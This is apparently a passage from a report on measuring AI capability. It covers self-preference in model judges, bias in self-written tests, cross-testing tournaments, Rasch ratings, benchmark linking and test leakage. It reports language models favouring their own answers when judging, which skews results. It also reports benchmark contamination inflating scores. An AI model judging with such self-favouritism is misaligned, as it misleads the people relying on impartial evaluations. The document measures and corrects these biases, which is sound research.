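Xu and colleagues' marking results fit a wider pattern. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge news summaries. The models, especially GPT-4, preferred their own summaries by more than the difference in quality seemed to justify. Human raters chose GPT-4's summaries over GPT-3.5's in only 57% of comparisons. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, the models that got better at recognising it also favoured it more.

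Favouritism is hard to tell from error, though. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful preference appeared mainly on questions the judge itself had got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem might accept any plausible wrong answer, whichever model wrote it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of being better than a correct one, but gave other models' wrong answers about a 41% chance. The paper also repeated experiments from four earlier papers with this control. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference,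 and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Newer models still favour their own answers when every judge sees the same ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four companies answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. As in the translation study, the other judges' self-preference inflates the figure, but with eight judges it does so by only about a seventh.

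Counting wins would have missed some of this bias. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 19% of its competitors', but the other judges ranked them even lower. The study can't show whose rankings were medically sounder, because the physicians' review was incomplete.

Hiding the authors' names offers little protection against self-preference. On 200 of the questions, the average self-preference was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so the judges seem to respond to something in the answers, such as style or the choice of evidence. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison by having models judge selections instead of written text. Self-preference then disappeared when the judges weren't told whose selections they were marking. But judges raised their scores for selections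 labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, even when the label was false. Hiding names is therefore still worthwhile, but it isn't enough for written answers.

Detailed marking criteria don't solve the problem either. Ansari and colleagues found about the same self-preference with and without a list of criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also reports self-preference when judges mark against set criteria. On a coding test, the bias remained among the answers whose wording was most predictable to each judge.

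### Ways to reduce self-bias

Yuan and colleagues designed a repair for each of the three causes in their experiment:

- To widen the topics, each model sees the lists of topics and other attributes that all the models proposed, and combines the best into a new list.
- To mix the wording, a randomly chosen model paraphrases each question.
- To correct the key, the author reads the other models' answers and reasoning, then decides on the answer again.

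They then pool questions from several models into one test. The table shows the average self-bias at each stage for one method of writing questions.

| Repairs | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Wider topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Corrected keys only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
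| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Correcting the answer keys reduced self-bias by 27% in language understanding but only 8% in mathematics, less than the keys' large share of the bias would suggest. This is probably because most of the mistakes remained. In mathematics, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

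Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. If seven models contribute equally, each writes only one question in seven. The other models' questions also favour their own authors, which offsets part of the remaining advantage. The self-bias of an equally weighted pool was 0.031 with three contributors and 0.008 with seven. Making such a pool four times longer left its self-bias almost unchanged, as expected of an error that comes from the generators. Pooling may still leave a model that contributed no questions at a disadvantage against those that did.

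The final step gives more weight to the contributors whose tests agree best with the rest. The procedure starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the pool. It then raises or lowers each contributor's weight according to how closely the scores on that contributor's test match the pooled scores, and repeats this until the weights settle. With seven contributors, the weights tracked the measured self-biases with a correlation of 0.95, but with three the correlation was only 0.45 and weighting barely improved the result. The method would also reduce the weight of a test that differed from the rest because it was better.

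Across three subjects and two ways of writing questions, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The procedure used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and requires access to several capable models.

For translation, Xu and colleagues tried choosing more varied passages. From each model's 200 passages, they selected the 50 least like the rest and the 50 most like the rest. The next table compares each model's advantage in rank on the two sets. A negative number means the model ranked lower on its own test than on the other models' tests.

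| Marker and passages | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate program, least varied | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Separate program, most varied | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| The model itself, least varied | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| The model itself, most varied | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Variety reduced the bias for all three models when a separate program marked the translations. When the models marked the translations themselves, much of the bias remained, and GPT's hardly changed. Builders who use this method therefore also need a separate marker, and they have to generate about four times as many passages as they keep.

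### Using other models as the standard of truth

Most of these measurements depend partly on a model's judgments. Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini to check whether answer keys were correct and to replace people in measuring the effect of topics. If o3-mini shares mistakes with GPT-4o, which comes from the same company, it will pass some of GPT-4o's wrong keys as correct. Xu and colleagues used the other two models' rankings as the standard, although a separate program also detected self-bias in the tests the models wrote.

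Asking more models doesn't necessarily produce better answer keys. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions written and reviewed by people. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a test builder without the true answers wouldn't know which model was right.

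A strong model that writes a test could make its answer key worse by deferring to weaker models. This may have happened slightly in Yuan and colleagues' study. After each model read the other models' answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of correct keys fell from 90.0% to 89.1%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 83.3% to 88.4%.

Agreement between models is more useful for finding answer keys that a person should check. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer, which the key marked as wrong. In six of these, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases are rare, and this check will miss any wrong key that the models agree with, which is the kind that raises their scores.

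Builders who can't compute the answers with a program should therefore also have an expert check a random sample. If about 15% of the keys are wrong, a sample of 200 items would estimate that error rate to within about 5 points. The error rate also limits how far wrong keys can shift scores. If 4% of the keys are wrong, any one score can be off by at most 4 points, and the gap between two systems by at most 8.

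## Having every system take the others' tests

A system may have an advantage on any test it wrote, so evaluators can use *cross-testing*, which scores each system only on tests that the others wrote. They don't need to estimate self-bias, because they leave out the affected scores.

Some test-writing rules make the author's advantage almost certain. In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents add a feature to a real program and hide a bug in it for another agent to fix. They accepted a bug only if a fresh copy of the agent that wrote it could fix it without being told it was there. When they repeated this check on a sample of accepted bugs, the fresh copies succeeded 91.7% of the time. Opponents fixed 85.1% of the bugs they faced.

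Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, found a similar effect when six language models wrote short programs and tried to predict the output of one another's. Once the researchers kept only questions that the model that wrote them could usually answer, the models mostly did best on their own questions. That filter inevitably gives the model that wrote a question some advantage, but many builders use a similar one to remove faulty questions.

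### Why two systems aren't enough

In 1535, the mathematicians Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each left 30 problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. The two scores alone can't show how much of Tartaglia's win came from solving problems well and how much from setting harder ones. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) based its test of 19 language models on this contest.

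The same problem arises if systems A and B from the earlier example take only each other's tests. A scores 70 on B's test, and B scores 94 on A's. The 24-point gap combines B's lead in ability with the extra difficulty of B's test, and we can't tell from these two scores how much each contributes.

A third system, C, makes this possible. Suppose the scores are:

| | A's test | B's test | C's test |
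|---|---|---|---|
| System A | – | 70 | 75 |
| System B | 94 | – | 82 |
| System C | 89 | 72 | – |

A and B have now both taken C's test, and B leads by 7 points. The other 17 points of the gap must come from the difficulty of B's test. We can also estimate B's lead indirectly by adding B's 5-point lead over C on A's test to C's 2-point lead over A on B's test, which again gives 7. If the two estimates differed by more than chance could explain, at least one test would favour one of the systems, or the systems would differ in more than one ability.

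*N* systems produce *N*(*N* − 1) scores. There are 2*N* − 1 unknowns: *N* abilities and *N* test difficulties, less one because the zero point is arbitrary. Two systems give two scores for three unknowns, and three systems give six scores for five. With 19 systems there are 342 scores for 37 unknowns, so one odd test distorts the estimates much less.

The own-test scores can then be used to calculate each system's self-bias. From the table, A should score 87 on its own test, which is B's 94 minus B's lead of 7. A actually scored 90, so its self-bias is 3 points. The same calculation gives B a self-bias of 3 points. These biases could not be calculated from the four scores of A and B alone, without the third system.

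### The Rasch model

Because adding and subtracting percentages is unreliable near 100%, the Rasch model works with the chance of a right answer instead:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The chance of a right answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty. Both are measured in *logits*, and each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.72.

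Two systems can get the same score on different tests and still differ greatly in ability. Suppose each scores 80%, but one test is a logit harder, and all items within a test are equally hard. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. On the easier test, the system that took the harder one would have odds of 4 × 2.72, or about 10.9 to 1, which is a score of about 92%. The other system would score about 60% on the harder test.

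A one-logit increase adds fewer percentage points to a score near 100%. It raises a score of 80% by 12 points but a score of 95% by only 3.

To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. It can't estimate the difficulty of an item that every system solved, because the fit keeps improving as the difficulty falls towards minus infinity. Programs therefore usually add a small penalty for extreme values.

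The model can rank systems differently from a simple count of right answers only when they took different items, as they do in cross-testing. It assumes that every item depends on the same single ability and separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply.

### Anchor items

Two systems can be compared without a third system if both take a shared set of anchor items. Suppose A and B each take a different private test, along with the same 50 anchor items. Their anchor scores show how much they differ in ability. Once that difference is accounted for, their private scores show how much the two tests differ in difficulty.

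The simplest version uses a single anchor. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared the difficulty of survey items on two scales, one from people's ratings of comments and one from language models' ratings. It used the sentiment item as the anchor, shifting the whole human scale by the gap between that item's two difficulties. The items on hate speech and dehumanisation then had different positions on the two scales. If models had also treated the sentiment item differently from people, the shift would have been wrong for every item. Evaluators should therefore use many anchors and check that they give similar shifts.

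Test-takers can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links parts of a benchmark through models that took all of them. This is easier with models than with people, who can rarely take every part of a large exam. Cross-testing works the same way, since each system links all the tests it takes.

Anchor items have to be near the level of the systems they are used to compare. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a panel of reference models to set the difficulty of its anchor items, then places newly generated items on the same scale. When a new model is far better than the panel, few anchors are near its level, so the estimate of its ability is imprecise. The method then generates harder items to extend the scale.

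### MathDuels

*MathDuels*, published in April 2026, had 19 entrants from nine companies. Some models entered twice, once with high and once with low reasoning effort. Each entrant wrote 30 problems across six fields of mathematics. For each problem, it wrote instructions for composing a hard problem, followed them, and then made the problem harder. Each problem's answer had to be a single mathematical expression.

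The other 18 entrants then tried each problem, and a program checked whether their answers were algebraically equal to the author's. If any solver's answer differed from the author's, GPT-5.4 acted as a verifier. It received the problem, the author's answer, and the differing answers with the solvers' reasoning. It could discard the problem as badly posed or replace the answer key.

For example, Kimi K2.5 generated a question about how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but most of the other models found the correct answer, 98, and the verifier corrected the key. On a self-generated test without this correction step, Kimi's mistake could have counted in its favour.

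The verifier discarded 11 of the 570 problems. The remaining 559, with 18 solvers each, gave 10,062 attempts.

The verifier, GPT-5.4, was also a contestant, which is a weakness. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two verifiers agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept. Each was wrong on one of the two problems where their answers differed. This agreement is reassuring, but Gemini was a contestant too, and different models often make the same mistakes. Problems on which every solver matches the author's answer also skip verification, so a mistake shared by the author and all the solvers would go undetected.

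The researchers then fitted a Rasch model to all the attempts at once, estimating 19 abilities and 559 difficulties. This adjusts for each AI system having skipped a different set of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest set, which the others solved only 62.9% of the time. It didn't attempt those problems itself, so its raw percentage would slightly overstate its ability.

They then converted logits to points like those used to rate chess players. One logit is about 174 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast is fixed at 1500. A model's solving rating is its ability on this scale, its writing rating is the average difficulty of its problems, and its overall rating is the average of the two. If a model got its own problem wrong, that problem could count for no more than the average difficulty of those it got right. This stops a model from gaining much by posing hard problems that it can't solve.

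The table shows six of the 19 entrants. All used high reasoning effort except the last.

| Model | Solving | Writing | Overall | Possible overall ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 | 2–6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 | 3–8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 | 7–14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 | 16–19 |

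The ranks are uncertain by about five places on average. This range is deliberately cautious because it compares the bottom of each model's margin of error with the top of every other model's. Part of the uncertainty comes from easy problems, since every solver got the same 220 or so problems right (39% of the total), and those can't separate one solver from another. The more than 10,000 attempts therefore provide less information than one would expect from their number.

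### What an overall rating measures

GPT-5.4 was the best solver in *MathDuels* but came second overall, because writing problems counts for half of the rating. The winner depends on this choice of equal weights. GPT-5.4 leads by 54 points in solving and trails by 151 in writing, so it would come first if solving counted for more than about 74% of the rating.

Some models ranked very differently as solvers and as writers. Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver but the worst writer, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver but the eighth-best writer. Models with high overall ratings can therefore have quite different strengths.

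The writing rating also depends on the instructions. Xu and colleagues had the four strongest writers produce problems in three ways. Models failed on 5.1% of attempts when the writer only wrote a problem, 9.5% when it first wrote its own instructions, and 25.0% when it also made the problem harder. Every entrant in the main tournament followed the same procedure, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but a different procedure might help some writers more than others.

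*SWE-Duel* has an even clearer example of how a combined rating can mislead. Claude Opus 4.8 entered with two *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. It did almost equally well at fixing bugs with both, winning 88.7% of its turns as the fixer with one and 87.3% with the other. But it won 27.3% of its turns as the author of bugs with the first harness and only 7.3% with the second. The two versions finished second and eighth out of 11 in the combined rating. Someone choosing an agent to fix bugs might wrongly conclude from those ranks that one was much better at the job.

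In that tournament, an author also lost a turn automatically if it failed to produce a valid bug. Minn and colleagues count this as part of the skill they want to measure, which is reasonable if the claim is about building and reviewing software in general. To support the claim that a system can solve problems, an evaluator should use the solving rating alone.

### The Token Games

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) have models write puzzles that a computer can check, which avoids the need for a verifier. Each puzzle is a short program that takes an input and returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. In one puzzle, the solver had to find a number between 10¹⁸ and 10⁶⁰ that is both a perfect square and a triangular number (a sum of the form 1 + 2 + 3 + … + n). A computer can check a proposed answer in a fraction of a second, even though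 finding one requires some number theory.

Any input that works counts as correct, even if the puzzle's author intended a different one. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a puzzle based on an encryption method, with 233341700023 as the intended solution. GPT-5.5 found that 1 also worked, an answer that would have been marked wrong against an ordinary answer key.

Two models play a duel of 14 rounds, taking turns as proposer. The proposer writes a puzzle and a solution. If the solution fails, the opponent gets a point. If it works, the opponent tries the puzzle, and the proposer gets a point if the opponent fails. If both succeed, the round is a draw. Each model sees the earlier rounds, so it can adjust the difficulty of its puzzles.

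The tournament had 18 entrants, including two models that also played at low reasoning effort. Every pair met six times, three with each model going first, for 918 duels. Proposers gave a wrong solution to their own puzzle 28.2% of the time. Opponents solved another 55.6% of the puzzles, so proposers won about one round in six. GPT-5.4 was by far the best proposer, winning 60.4% of its rounds in that role.

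Henniger and Poesia used the *Bradley–Terry model* to calculate ratings from the duels. It has the same formula as the Rasch model, with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty. The resulting ranking was almost identical to one based only on how the models did as proposers, partly because a solver never earns a point for solving a valid puzzle under the rules.

GPT-5.5 at low effort solved 89.3% of the valid puzzles it faced, the fifth-best result, but finished 14th because 66.4% of its own puzzles came with a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 69.5% but finished 11th. Its puzzles almost never stumped anyone, but only 3.2% of them came with a wrong solution. Knowing one's own limits is a real skill, but as a measure of problem-solving, these ratings put the two models in the wrong order.

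#### Comparison with expert-written tests

The ratings broadly match scores on tests that people wrote. Their rank correlation was 0.84 with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 0.77 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 0.72 with SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects.

Henniger and Poesia write that all their correlations survive a correction for the number of tests they ran, but in their table, the correlations with SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam narrowly miss the usual significance threshold under the strictest correction. A more important limit is that the models vary widely in ability. The weakest, GPT-4o, scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the strongest scored 45.9%. Most sensible tests would put models that far apart in roughly the same order. The correlations are therefore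 good evidence that the duels measure general ability, though only weak evidence that they can separate two models of similar ability.

The tournament cost $2,348 in fees to model providers, compared with the $500,000 in prizes that Humanity's Last Exam offered for its questions. The rankings from the three repetitions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with one another, so one-third of the duels would have been nearly as informative.

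#### Checks on bias

Henniger and Poesia also tested whether models solve puzzles from their own company's models more easily. After allowing for each proposer's and solver's general strength, the advantage was about half a percentage point and could easily be due to chance. This fits the earlier evidence that self-bias is small when a program decides what is correct.

In a second check, separate from the duels, three fixed solvers tried every valid puzzle. The share of each proposer's puzzles that they failed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with how often that proposer had stumped its opponents in the duels. One of the three solvers was also an entrant, but the result suggests that the duels measured how hard the puzzles were rather than the weaknesses of particular opponents. Every proposer also faced all 17 other entrants, strong and weak, which limits the effect of any one opponent's weaknesses.

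### Linking whole benchmarks

The same mathematics can link benchmarks that different teams built, as long as some models have taken more than one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They predict each score with this formula:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(slope × (difficulty − capability)))

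Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a single difficulty value. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how fast scores on it rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most.

Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. An early model and a recent one might have no test in common, because the recent one would get nearly everything right on the old tests and the early one nearly everything wrong on the new ones. Models released in the years between provide the overlap. To strengthen these connections, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

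An evaluator could place a self-generated test on such a scale if enough outside systems took it. The evaluator would estimate the test's difficulty without its author's score, and could then compare that score with the prediction. No statistical method can place a test that only its author has taken, because nothing links it to the other tests.

The estimates have known weaknesses. The estimated difficulty of a new, very hard benchmark is probably too high at first, because nearly every model scores close to zero, which gives little information. Some of the data come from outside sources that did not test every model with the same set-up. Because the method treats each benchmark as one data point per model, splitting a benchmark in two would double its influence without adding evidence.

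A single capability number also hides specialisation. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified and worse on the image-based test GeoBench. Google's Gemini models show roughly the reverse. Which family scores higher overall can therefore depend on how many coding and image tests are included.

### Pooling tests made for each system

Another approach is to generate test items separately for each system, combine them, and have every system take the whole set. In *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (2022), Dang, Akgün and colleagues did this for four *constraint solvers*, programs that find schedules, routes or packing plans that obey a list of rules. The problem of choosing fair test items is the same for these solvers as for language models.

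For each solver, a generator searched for problems that took the solver between 10 seconds and 20 minutes to finish, so that none was too easy or too hard for it. The researchers took at most 50 of these per solver for each of five kinds of problem, and ran all four solvers on the combined set. Earlier rankings came from a competition with only 5 to 10 problems of each kind.

The larger sets changed some results. On a scheduling task, OR-Tools, the usual winner of the competition, swapped places with a solver called Chuffed, and the other two solvers also swapped places. Yuck had scored zero on a construction-planning task in the competition, but it no longer scored zero on the larger set. On other tasks, the solvers' order hardly changed.

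Unlike cross-testing, this method counts each solver's own problems in its score. That gives every solver an advantage, because by design it can solve all the problems generated for it. These advantages would roughly balance if every solver contributed the same number of problems, but the search found only four suitable carpet-cutting problems and one routing problem for OR-Tools, while other solvers could contribute up to 50. OR-Tools therefore benefited less than the others. An evaluator could avoid this bias by comparing each pair of solvers only on problems generated for the other two.

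Dang and colleagues also searched for problems on which one chosen solver beats another. They found 431 construction-planning problems on which Yuck did better than OR-Tools, although Yuck had lost to OR-Tools on every competition problem. This shows that OR-Tools isn't always better, but a targeted search can't show how common the problems that favor Yuck are.

### What the results still depend on

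#### Related systems

Leaving out a system's own items doesn't remove items written by related models. Five of the 19 entrants in *MathDuels* were OpenAI models and four were Google models. GPT-5.4 at high effort skipped its own 30 problems but could still face those written by GPT-5.4 at low effort, which is the same model set to do less reasoning. If a company's models share habits, a company with many entrants gains an advantage. *The Token Games* found no such advantage, but its puzzles had no answer keys, so related models could not gain from shared mistakes. A cautious evaluator would leave out all items written by models from the same company and check whether the ranking changes.

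In educational testing, an item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if it favours one group over another of equal ability. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies this idea to model families. Its method estimates how much each item favours a family beyond what general ability predicts, then scores the models on the items with the least favouritism.

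Deleting the other items could change what the test covers, so the method groups items by subject and difficulty and gives the remaining items in each group more weight. If 5 of the 20 items in a group remain, each counts four times. The method also chooses items using models from half of the companies and tests the other half's models on them, so that no model affects which items it is tested on.

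#### Who takes part

Ratings also depend on the other participants. In *SWE-Duel*, Kimi K2.7 Code won 17.9% of the turns in which opponents tried to fix its bugs. When a fixed reference agent tried the same 13 bugs, it fixed all of them. Minn and colleagues suggest that Kimi's wins came from a few weak opponents. They may be right, but 13 bugs are too few to be sure. Even if the reference agent had a 17.9% chance of failing on each bug, it would fix all 13 about 8% of the time.

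Adding a model can shift all the other models' ratings. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) reports that one addition raised DeepSeek V3's Bradley–Terry rating from 1963 to 1981, and treats this as a serious instability. On the usual chess scale, though, an 18-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent gives a 52.6% chance of winning, and a shift that affects all the models equally doesn't change any comparison. The order of the models matters more, and it has been fairly stable. Gould and colleagues found that questions from four weaker models were enough to rank two stronger ones, and that the order hardly changed when the stronger models wrote questions too.

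A newcomer doesn't always have to play everyone. Gemini 3.1 Pro joined *SWE-Duel* late and played five of the ten existing entrants, which cost a total of $243 instead of an estimated $379. It came last, and the order of the others stayed the same. Placing a newcomer in the crowded middle of the ranking would probably take more matches.

The participants also decide what the test covers. In *The Token Games*, about half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and 80.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's used operations on binary digits. Replacing either model would change the mix of subjects. If every participant has the same blind spot, the test may have no questions about it. Gould and colleagues suggest giving the models varied starting material to reduce this risk, but someone other than the participants would have to choose that material.

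#### A relative scale

Cross-testing can only measure systems against one another. If every model in *MathDuels* became one logit better and wrote problems one logit harder, the pattern of right and wrong answers would stay the same, and so would the ratings. Evaluators can detect such a change by keeping an old version of a model, or some of the old problems, in the tournament as anchors.

GPT-5.4's rating of 2268 means that it is about 4.4 logits ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast on problems that these 19 entrants chose to write. The rating doesn't measure how much mathematics GPT-5.4 can do.

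## Building a shared benchmark

In cross-testing, the competitors decide what the test covers. With a shared benchmark, an organiser decides, and every system answers the same fixed set of items under the same conditions. Difficulty then cancels when we subtract one score from another:

A's score − B's score = (A's ability − B's ability) + (A's advantage on this test − B's advantage on this test)

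An advantage is anything that raises a system's score on this test without raising its ability, such as having written the items, having trained on them or being graded more leniently. Most design choices in a shared benchmark are meant to keep the difference in advantage between systems close to zero.

### The common task method

The problem is older than language models. Clark, Collins and Lowerre (1981) complained in *A formalization of performance specifications for discrete utterance recognition systems* that many makers of speech recognisers claimed "99+ percent recognition accuracy", but few would say which words, speakers or background noise they had tested. They proposed a standard way to describe the test data, which would have helped buyers understand each claim. Two makers could still have used tests of very different difficulty.

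American research funders went further and gave every team the same test. David Donoho's 2017 history of data science, following an account by the linguist Mark Liberman, begins in the 1960s, when John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed machine translation for the US government and judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit". American work on machine translation nearly stopped for decades. It recovered after a team at IBM made definite progress with Canadian government documents in English and French. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted what Liberman calls the common task framework. DARPA paid the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to prepare hidden test data and score the teams. NIST had been supplying speech researchers with test sets and procedures since 1987, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*.

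Donoho lists three ingredients: a public training set, competitors who each use it to build a system for the same task, and a referee who runs each system on hidden data and reports the score automatically. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall that their organisation, the Linguistic Data Consortium, started in 1992 because an early shortage of shared data was holding research back.

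Liberman found that under this method, error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they neared a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. Progress usually came from many small improvements, and even a 1% change could be a reason to celebrate. Teams could not detect gains that small if each used its own test. Donoho argues that machine learning has succeeded essentially where researchers applied the method systematically. This pattern may overstate the method's effect, because tasks that a referee can score automatically may also be easier to make progress on.

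### One set of items, from an author who doesn't compete

A fixed set of items removes differences in test difficulty, but only among the systems tested on it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected published scores for leading models, mid-sized models and Indian models. Of seven general benchmarks, only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam had a score from each of the three groups. The best Indian model scored 90.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 98.6% on MATH-500, but the developers of the four leading models no longer reported scores on either.

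If the organiser writes the test and has no system in the competition, no competitor gets an advantage from having written it. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) tests research-level physics using only problems that physicists wrote by hand. An organiser who uses a language model to write or mark items loses some of this independence, because that model, or one related to it, may also be in the competition.

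### Hidden answers and a reserve

Published benchmarks end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are language models trained on large amounts of text but not further trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out the benchmark's next questions in order, with their answers, although none were in its input.

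The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. By that rule, ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models over 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. The original average therefore can't support the claim that ERNIE is the best, but the adjusted one doesn't prove that it is the weakest, because it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems anyway. On HumanEval, for example, the adjustment cuts its score from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely far below its real ability.

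Organisers can hide only the answers to a test or the questions as well. *CritPt* keeps the solutions to its 70 test problems private. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, also hides the questions and publishes only the method, the results and some sample items that never counted towards a score. It warns that some risk of exposure remains because it doesn't replace its hidden items. Donoho's referee ran the competitors' programs, but someone testing a commercial language model usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers. An organiser with a reserve set of questions can switch to it if the first set leaks.

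Hiding the marking rules during a test also doesn't guarantee that a system never saw them in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which AI agents complete computer tasks and hidden tests check the results. One task asked for four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When prompted to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included the four ranges that the hidden test uses. Music textbooks give standard ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's ordinary work on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3.

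### One way of running and marking

Even on the same items, scores are comparable only if the systems ran under the same conditions. Türkoğlu reviewed 40 model reports and found that teams more often copy rivals' scores than rerun the rival models under one set-up. Only eight of the reports included any evaluation by an outside party. Teams sometimes have to copy scores because they can't run a rival's model, but readers then need to know which scores were copied.

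Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 on models whose weights are public, so the counts may not apply to closed models. Two language models read each report independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on these questions, scoring 0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

The set-up can affect scores as much as the choice of model. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested four models on 41 electrical engineering problems, using two harnesses. The table gives average scores out of 1.

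| Model | With OpenCode | With Aider |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The order of the bottom three models reverses when the harness changes from OpenCode to Aider. Each score comes from a single run, so the small gaps could be due to chance, but GLM-4.6's drop of 0.34 is large. If one developer reported GLM-4.6's score with OpenCode and another reported Haiku's with Aider, GLM-4.6 would appear to lead by 0.27. When both models use the same harness, GLM-4.6 leads by 0.07 with OpenCode and trails by 0.07 with Aider.

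Using the same harness for every model doesn't make it equally suitable for all of them. Aider is a tool for editing code, but these tasks required written answers. An organiser can test each model with several harnesses, or let each developer use its own and state that the scores compare whole agents.

### Limits on repeated submissions

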